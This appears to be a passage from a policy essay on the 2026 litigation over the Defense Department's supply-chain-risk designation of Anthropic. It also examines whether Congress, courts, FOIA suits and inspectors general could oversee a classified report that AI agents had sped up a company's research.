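In April, the D.C. Circuit sided with the Defense Department in much the same dispute, refusing to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the Supply Chain Security Act. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during a war, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026).

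On September 25, a federal court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing national security work that the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Katsas had explained this concern at a hearing in May, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. He thought it hardly mattered which model the military was using, because the one it would need in three months would be "totally different." This is a good reply to the point about back doors, because a company that cannot access the version of Claude now in use still trains the next one, and could train it to refuse certain tasks.

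But any developer could do that. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly because it had announced which military uses it would resist, so the evidence that it was dangerous was largely the speech that Lin held was constitutionally protected. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said in May that she saw no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach."

The technology industry had mostly supported Anthropic. The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadened what could count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

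According to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The government had 60 days to appeal Lin's judgment, but it is unclear whether it did. Unless the D.C. Circuit changes its decision, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

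### The suit over the June directive

In June, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. According to Protect Democracy, the department had never used its export powers to control access to an AI model.

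The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge probably had no access left to restore. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Similar suits would also be difficult because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court. A customer would probably have to argue that the directive violated the Constitution or that the department had no power to issue it.

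### Did public evidence make the difference?

The suits by Anthropic and Protect Democracy offer only a weak contrast. Anthropic won one ruling with public evidence of retaliation but lost another over the same dispute. Protect Democracy asked for the rules themselves, and the government refused to release the records, citing a list of exemptions that no judge is known to have accepted. The suits were also at different stages, since Judge Lin gave her final judgment six months after Trump's ban, while Protect Democracy's suit was only two months old when the government refused.

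When the government punishes a company, it has to give reasons, and a judge can compare them with dates, emails and what officials did later. When an agency withholds a document, however, it describes the document and predicts what would happen if people read it. The judge can check the description by reading the document but has little evidence to check the prediction against.

Anthropic also benefited because Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions before anyone had written the justification. If officials prepared a classified memorandum first and did not show their irritation publicly, a judge would find much less evidence against them. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June, the government issued no public order, so a court would have had little to review.

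A company may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic negotiated over the June directive and had both models available again in under three weeks, while Lin's first order in the Defense Department case took four weeks. Developers that need the government's cooperation for their next release have good reason to settle privately, in which case no judge examines the government's claim.

### How much judges should defer

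Officials know more than judges about what the military needs, and they have to answer for the consequences if a system fails in combat. People could die if the military is mistakenly ordered to keep using unreliable software, whereas a mistaken designation may cost a company a great deal of money. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the phrase "national security" should not end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of essential AI.

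Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argued that courts must distinguish genuine security judgments from pretextual ones. The Anthropic dispute suggests how. Judges have good reason to defer to officials on whether a future model might refuse a military task, because that is a technical prediction. They don't need technical expertise to determine whether an official wrote the justification after the decision, or whether the department gave the company a hearing.

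Cases are harder when officials have both a reasonable fear and a bad motive. If courts defer to them, the company loses revenue, and other developers may learn to keep quiet about military uses they consider dangerous. Lin's approach protects those developers better, but it could also make it harder for the department to act quickly on a real risk from a supplier that is also a critic.

### The five questions

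Officials told AI companies which partners could use a model early and showed some of the companies the framework. Protect Democracy received only descriptions of those records. In Anthropic's suit in San Francisco, the public could read much of the evidence the judge relied on.

Anthropic obtained its first court order within a month of the ban. Protect Democracy waited 84 days before receiving a refusal. More than two weeks after it sued, officials were still sending companies lists of approved partners.

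The judges could compare the date of a memorandum with the date of a ban without knowing how Claude works, but they had more trouble assessing what a future model might do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that, at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's distrust of its supplier were reason enough for the designation. That reasoning favors the government when judges are uncertain, because almost any fear seems reasonable if nobody can predict how a model will behave.

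Lin could cancel a designation and stop agencies from enforcing it, but she could not make the department trust Anthropic or buy from it again. The judge in the FOIA case can order the government to release the framework but cannot make officials write down a legal basis they never recorded.

The Defense Department had to give the court its records, so the public learned in detail how the department had justified punishing an AI company. By early November, the FOIA suit had revealed the framework's title, date and length, but none of its text.

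## Would these checks work if AI research progress were classified

If the government classified progress in AI research, oversight would depend on the same committees, courts and reporting laws as in earlier cases. This table compares those cases on the five questions.

| Case | Who knew | When | Could they understand it? | What could they do? | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
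| Atomic bomb funding, 1944 | Seven congressional leaders | Four years after the first spending | Barely, with no scientist or aide to consult | Refuse money and risk a wartime crisis | The bomb in 1945, the funding story much later |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | 18 members and their staff | Often before a decision, but late for bad news | Mostly, with about 20 staff members | Rewrite budgets, delay plans, draft laws | Much about civilian power, little about weapons |
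| *Reynolds*, 1953 | No judge | Never during the case | Probably, if they had read the report | Insist on reading it, which the Supreme Court declined to do | The accident report, in 2000 |
| Church Committee, 1975–76 | A Senate committee and its staff | After the abuses | Yes, after 15 months of investigation | Publish findings | 14 volumes |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | A trial judge | Before publication | With difficulty, because experts disagreed | Block the article, for about six months | The article, later that year |
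| Groom Lake suits, from 1994 | Judges, through the Air Force's explanations | After the burning | In part | Order a report published, until the president exempted the base | Never what the base had burned |
| Bulk telephone records, 2006–15 | The surveillance court and the intelligence committees | The court, before approving collection | Not fully, since the court misunderstood the NSA's searches for over two years | Judges could restrict it, members could only hint at it | The program, from a leak in 2013 |
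| CIA detention study, 2009–14 | The Senate committee and its staff | After the program ended | Yes, from millions of pages of records | Publish a summary | About 500 pages of 6,700 |
| Frontier AI review rules, 2026 | Selected companies, but no committee known to have the text | Before officials finished them | Members knew the models but not the threshold | Mostly write letters | An outline, from press reports |
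| Anthropic's San Francisco suit, 2026 | A judge | Within a month of the ban | Yes, because much depended on dates and emails | Cancel the designation | Much of the evidence |

In the stronger cases, overseers could check officials' claims against the government's own records. Senate staff compared the CIA's statements about interrogation with its cables, and Judge Rita Lin compared the date of a memorandum with the date of the ban it was supposed to justify. Neither comparison required much technical knowledge. But the Church Committee and the detention study came after the events they examined. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard about plans much earlier but mainly pushed for more weapons and reactors.

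These are also the cases that became public. If a committee supervised a secret program well, outsiders might never find out, so the comparison may make closed oversight look worse than it is.

### A classified report on research speed

Suppose an American company tells a federal agency that AI agents have tripled the speed of its research, and the agency classifies the report.

The agency could probably classify its own copy and any analysis it wrote. The company's internal records are harder to classify, since the government neither owns them nor paid for them. The White House order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Company employees with authorized access to the classified report could challenge its classification. Agencies must protect such people from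 retribution and let them appeal to an interagency panel, but the employees could not argue their case publicly.

If the agency were the NSA, the intelligence committees would have a strong claim to be told. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* section requires agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. Congress intended this to mean complete and timely notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, but it set no deadline in days. The NSA could invoke the "due regard" clause, which extends to "other exceptionally sensitive matters," and tell only the four committee leaders.

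The NSA might restrict the report further by putting it in a controlled access program, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to a special access program. Under the U.S. Code, the agency would have to notify the intelligence committees, the Appropriations Committees and the four party leaders before creating such a program or a new compartment within one. The director of national intelligence must also brief them on each program at least twice a year. But the agency does not have to wait after giving notice, and it could probably add the report to an existing compartment without notifying them again.

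The Commerce Department runs the government's main AI testing unit, so it might well be the agency that received the report. Three of its officials can classify information, up to the Secret level, according to the Department of Commerce. The department has no general duty to tell Congress about such a document, so it could keep an ordinary Secret report indefinitely without informing any member. The U.S. Code would require it to notify party leaders and several committees, then wait 30 days, before starting a special access program, but that rule doesn't cover single documents. The secretary of commerce is also not among the six officials who can create such a program without special authorization from the president.

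The secretary of energy has the broadest written duty. The U.S. Code section *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) requires the secretary to keep the committees that oversee the department "fully and currently informed" of the secretary's activities. It states no exception for sensitive matters, but it has no deadline either. Congress wrote this rule in 1977, when it abolished the Joint Committee, and placed it in the atomic energy laws, so officials could argue that it covers only nuclear work. The committees could reply that the same section expressly limits the Defense and State Departments' duties to nuclear matters but does not limit the energy secretary's. The committees' reading fits the text better, though the officials' may be closer to what Congress intended.

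A White House office might have to tell even fewer people. The U.S. Code section *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires parts of the government not covered by the other reporting rules to notify only the four party leaders in Congress, 30 days before a sensitive program begins. If this section applied to a White House office, the office would not have to notify any committee.

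None of these laws sets a deadline in days for telling Congress about an individual report. The company also has some influence over which members find out, because it chooses which agency to approach.

### Is the report an "intelligence activity"?

The NSA has to inform the committees only about "intelligence activities," and an American company's account of its own productivity may not count as one. The U.S. Code defines the term only in part, by including covert action and financial intelligence. The resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, has a fuller definition. It includes collecting, analyzing or using information that relates both to a foreign country and to American defense, foreign policy or national security, as well as countering similar activities directed against the United States.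 It also includes information about people inside the country if officials think their political or related activities may threaten internal security.

A statement that a company's research has sped up fits none of these descriptions well. NSA lawyers could say that the agency received the report through its work testing AI models or securing computer networks, and that this work is not intelligence. The committees would have a much better argument once NSA analysts compared the company with Chinese developers or used the report to protect it from foreign spies. The committees could also point out that the resolution lists what the term "includes," which leaves room for other activities.

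The same resolution also gives the Senate committee authority over funding for all of the NSA's activities, but only for the intelligence activities of the State Department and the FBI. The committee could therefore ask about the report during its yearly budget review even if the reporting law did not apply. But someone on the committee would first have to suspect that the report existed.

### Who could sue, and with what evidence

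A reporter or nonprofit group could request the report under FOIA and sue if the agency refused. The requester would not have to show any harm beyond the refusal, but would have to guess that the report existed, and the agency might decline to confirm or deny that. Even if a judge found that officials had classified the report improperly, the government could try to withhold it as confidential business information, and that argument seems strong for a company's unpublished research results.

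People who feared harm from faster AI research would have trouble establishing standing to sue, because a danger that depends on models nobody has built yet would rarely meet the "certainly impending" standard of *Clapper v. Amnesty International*.

The company would have the best evidence, since it wrote the report and kept the records behind it. If officials used the report to restrict the company's products, the company could sue, as Anthropic did, although the government might claim the state secrets privilege over some of the evidence. A company that had volunteered the information would probably prefer to negotiate.

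An employee the company fired for raising concerns would have a clear injury and firsthand knowledge. But the government could claim the privilege in that suit too. If the dispute concerned a secret agreement between the company and the agency, the government could also invoke the *Totten* bar and ask the court to dismiss the case outright.

Members of Congress could not easily enforce the reporting laws themselves. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members generally cannot sue over a loss of power that belongs to Congress as a whole. A committee could subpoena the report, but enforcing the subpoena in court could take years.

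### What differs from the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project needed public money, so officials eventually had to tell someone in Congress what it was for. An AI company can fund its research through investors and customers, and an agency can store the resulting report without asking for new funds. Congress could still cut the agency's budget or attach conditions to government contracts with the company. But it would have to pass a law to restrict privately funded research, and the members who had read the report could not tell their colleagues why the law was needed.

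The Army directed the bomb project and could demand answers from the scientists working on it. In the hypothetical case, the experts work for the company, so officials might know only what the company chose to tell them, much like a member of Congress at an agency briefing. Officials would also struggle to verify that research was three times as fast. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. These measures can give conflicting results, for example if agents write most of the code but experiments must still wait for chips.

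Secrecy is also harder to maintain when a private company has the information. Employees can leave for a competitor, and the company may want investors to know how productive it is. The government might be unable to keep the tripling secret for long, even if it had good reasons to try.

A technology that improves quickly also leaves less time for oversight. If research ran three times as fast, three months' worth of research at the old pace would happen during the 30-day wait before a new special access program, and three years' worth during a yearly budget cycle. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for the government to refuse its request for the AI review rules, and more than eight months' worth would happen in that time.

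This arithmetic may overstate the problem, because chips, data or the time needed to run experiments could keep faster research from producing proportionally better models. It could also understate the problem if better models kept speeding up research. Clymer and colleagues are most concerned about AI agents reaching catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little additional computing power or human help. If that happened, a committee that received annual reports might learn of it too late to respond.

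Few members or judges could assess what the tripling meant. They could not learn from using an AI model how much faster the next one would arrive, and the company's own researchers might disagree about that.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, argues that AI makes the usual problems of secrecy worse. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she calls national security decisions one "black box" because classification hides them from most outsiders, and AI another because users and even programmers often cannot explain how a system reached its answer. When an agency uses AI for secret work, its overseers have trouble seeing the decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand it.

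Deeks thinks this affects how overseers decide whether the use of an AI tool was legal, whether its advice was good, and who was responsible if it made a mistake. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that members of Congress may not know why an AI weapon failed or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Secrecy can also make the original decisions worse. An excerpt from the book in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* explains that fewer people contribute to a secret policy, and that officials can more easily conceal their errors afterward.

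Deeks was writing about the government's own use of AI, so her argument only partly fits the hypothetical case, in which the agency has received a report and has not necessarily used AI to make any decision. But the opacity she describes could exist inside the company if its agents designed and tested new models faster than employees could follow. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details of their systems even when AI does most of the research. If developers lacked that understanding, a classified report could accurately describe the speed of the work even though the people who wrote it only partly understood what the work had produced.

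Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that at a 2025 discussion of the book, law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the sensitive techniques that intelligence agencies already use. His point is persuasive for a tool that officials can test against known answers, such as one that identifies vehicles in photographs, but less persuasive for automated research, because nobody can test a forecast about future models that way.

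Two other panelists expected AI to become much more capable, making many current assumptions about governing it obsolete. One of them, Alan Rozenshtein, warned that AI could let the executive act faster than the other branches could react. But he also thought it could help government lawyers work more efficiently and rationally. Overseers might also benefit from using AI to search large collections of records, though the executive would still have to hand them over.

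Deeks is right that opacity makes the technology itself harder to judge, but many oversight failures involve more ordinary questions. The Anthropic ruling in San Francisco depended more on skipped steps than on how Claude worked. In the hypothetical case, overseers could likewise check when the agency received the report, who read it and whether anyone acted on it.

Deeks also looks to foreign allies, states and technology companies, which sometimes know about secret work and can influence it. "None of them is perfect," she said in a March 2026 lecture described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). By the time of the panel she had become more pessimistic about companies, which seemed less interested in the ethics of technology than when she began the book. Patel doubts that companies will restrain the agencies, because the companies promote AI as a national security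 necessity and warn against regulation.

### Would a few cleared members be enough?

Supporters of closed oversight could argue that a few cleared members are the right people to read such a report. If news got out that AI agents had tripled a company's research speed, foreign rivals would learn that the method works and that the company is worth stealing from. The public could not check the claim anyway, while party leaders and committee chairs could take concerns directly to the president. Deeks (2023) notes in *Who's Tackling Classified AI?* that diplomats, intelligence officers, military specialists and lawyers in the executive branch see problems differently, so a secret program can still face disagreement inside the government.

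A few members can also force a quick vote on publishing secrets. Under the U.S. Senate resolution, the intelligence committee must meet to vote within five days of a member's request. If a dispute with the president reaches the full Senate, senators must finish their closed debate within nine days of session. The process could take about a month, far less than most lawsuits.

This is a good case for keeping the details of the research secret, and perhaps for keeping the whole report secret for a short time. It is a weaker case for keeping the whole report secret permanently. The seven leaders of 1944 had to trust Stimson, and Senator Jay Rockefeller could not consult a technician about the surveillance program in 2003. The disclosure procedure is useless if the committee has never received the report. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was small but powerful, and it had a staff, regular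 access to scientists and control over legislation, which members at an occasional leaders-only briefing do not have.

Closed oversight also leaves voters out of the decision. To judge whether Congress should regulate AI research, they may need to know that it has become much faster, though not how the agents work.

### A duty to inform Congress

Congress could require agencies to report on AI directly, whether or not the information counts as intelligence. Deeks (2023) proposed in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* that the president sign a written determination before the government used high-risk AI, such as a system that could start an armed conflict on its own. The president would have to notify certain committees shortly afterward and keep them "fully and currently informed," including about significant failures.

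That proposal concerns AI that the government uses, so it would not cover the hypothetical report. Congress would need a separate rule for what agencies learn about private research. The rule could require any agency told of a large increase in research speed to inform named committees within, say, seven days. This would close the gap at the Commerce Department and make it matter less which agency the company approached. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act as making Commerce notify Congress after a report of a serious incident, but a productivity gain might not qualify.

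Patel objects that existing notification laws assume a distinct event, such as a covert operation, while AI systems may run all the time. Research speed may also rise gradually, with no obvious day on which a duty to report would begin. Congress could respond by requiring regular reports as well as notice of large jumps. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate what they received. Requiring an agency to send a report does not ensure that the report is useful. *Binders won't stop bullets*, in the Washington Examiner, made this point about a 2026 defense law that requires reports on the security of military AI, arguing that the contents of the Pentagon's security framework mattered more than whether the report arrived.

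### A joint committee with technical staff

Deeks has also suggested a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a subcommittee for national security. Its permanent staff would study the technology and its effects on society, like an in-house research institute. Members could build experience over several years, and all agencies could report to the committee. It would also be better able to compare a company's claims with those of its competitors.

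The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best precedent for a specialized oversight committee, and also the best argument against one, because members who specialize in a technology may come to see its progress as their own success. That risk seems real for AI, given the bipartisan belief, noted by Patel in summarizing Deeks, that the United States needs AI to compete with China. A committee that held this belief might treat a tripling of research speed as good news and ask few questions about it.

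Congress could reduce the danger by letting other committees keep their access to the same information. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people see overlapping committees as a strength because more members learn about secret activities. Others think the overlap weakens each committee. Existing committees would also have to give up some authority, which helps explain why Congress never created the joint intelligence committee that the 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004.

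### Cleared technical advisers for courts

Judges could appoint cleared experts to help them assess secret evidence about AI, much as the surveillance court appoints outside advocates. In the FOIA suit over the hypothetical report, an expert could explain whether publishing the figure for research speed would reveal how the company had achieved that speed. The judge might then order the government to release the figure but let it withhold the method.

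Congress could also require the government to give judges better evidence. Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about the training data and error rates of AI used to support surveillance requests. Patel is less confident that it would, and suggests that Congress require officials to provide such information.

The main difficulty is finding advisers who are both expert and independent. Many people who understand automated AI research work for the few companies that do it, own shares in them, or hope to work for them. Giving such a person a competitor's secrets could harm that competitor even if nothing leaked to a foreign government. Academic researchers would have fewer conflicts but might know less about the companies' latest internal systems. Advisers also cannot help a court until someone brings a case the court can hear.

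### Inspectors general and protected disclosures

An inspector general could check whether an agency had handled the report properly without deciding whether the company's claim was true. The CIA's inspector general already reports to the intelligence committees twice a year. De Mooy proposes requiring agencies that review AI models to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to publish required reports.

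Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and the president can remove them. Their authority also covers an agency's programs more clearly than a private company's research. If a company gave the agency a misleading figure, an inspector general might find that officials had followed every rule and still miss the error.

Employees may know more. The U.S. Code already requires secrecy agreements for private individuals in intelligence work to state that the agreements do not bar disclosures to Congress. Congress could extend this rule to all classified AI work and forbid companies to punish employees who use it. Without a ban on punishment, an engineer whose agreement allows disclosure might still fear losing their job.

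Companies could object that an employee may see only part of a project and raise a false alarm, or tell a member of Congress who has no secure way to store the information. They might respond to a broad disclosure right by letting fewer employees see safety results, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem. Congress could limit this risk by naming cleared staff to receive the disclosures. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff, which would give them information without waiting for one person to risk coming forward.

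### Published statistics and expiry dates

The government could publish general figures while keeping technical details secret. De Mooy wants annual statistics on how many AI models officials review, how long the reviews take and how they end. There is a precedent in export controls, where the government has long published technical thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while classifying its methods of assessment. For automated research, officials could report how many companies said that AI had at least doubled their research speed. Patel argues that the release of surveillance court opinions shows that agencies can often disclose more than they first suggest.

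Only a few companies build frontier AI, so even an industry-wide total could reveal one company's position. Officials could publish broad ranges after a delay, but figures several months old might be out of date in a fast-moving field. Statistics can also mislead when officials choose what to count. For instance, the FBI's published totals of searches for Americans' data left out searches made through a filter because nobody had counted them.

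De Mooy would add a rule that if officials repeatedly failed to report, their authority to review models would lapse or return to Congress for renewal. This would give them a reason to publish, but only if the reviews stopped when the authority lapsed, unlike the surveillance that continued after Section 702 lapsed. Ending the reviews would also not slow a company's private research, and it could leave the government knowing less.

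Congress could instead set a shorter time limit on the secrecy, since the usual 10-year term could outlast many generations of AI models. A six-month limit might suit a figure for research speed better than a description of the method behind it. Officials might renew the secrecy every six months, so Congress would also have to require them to send a written reason for each renewal to a committee whose staff could judge it.
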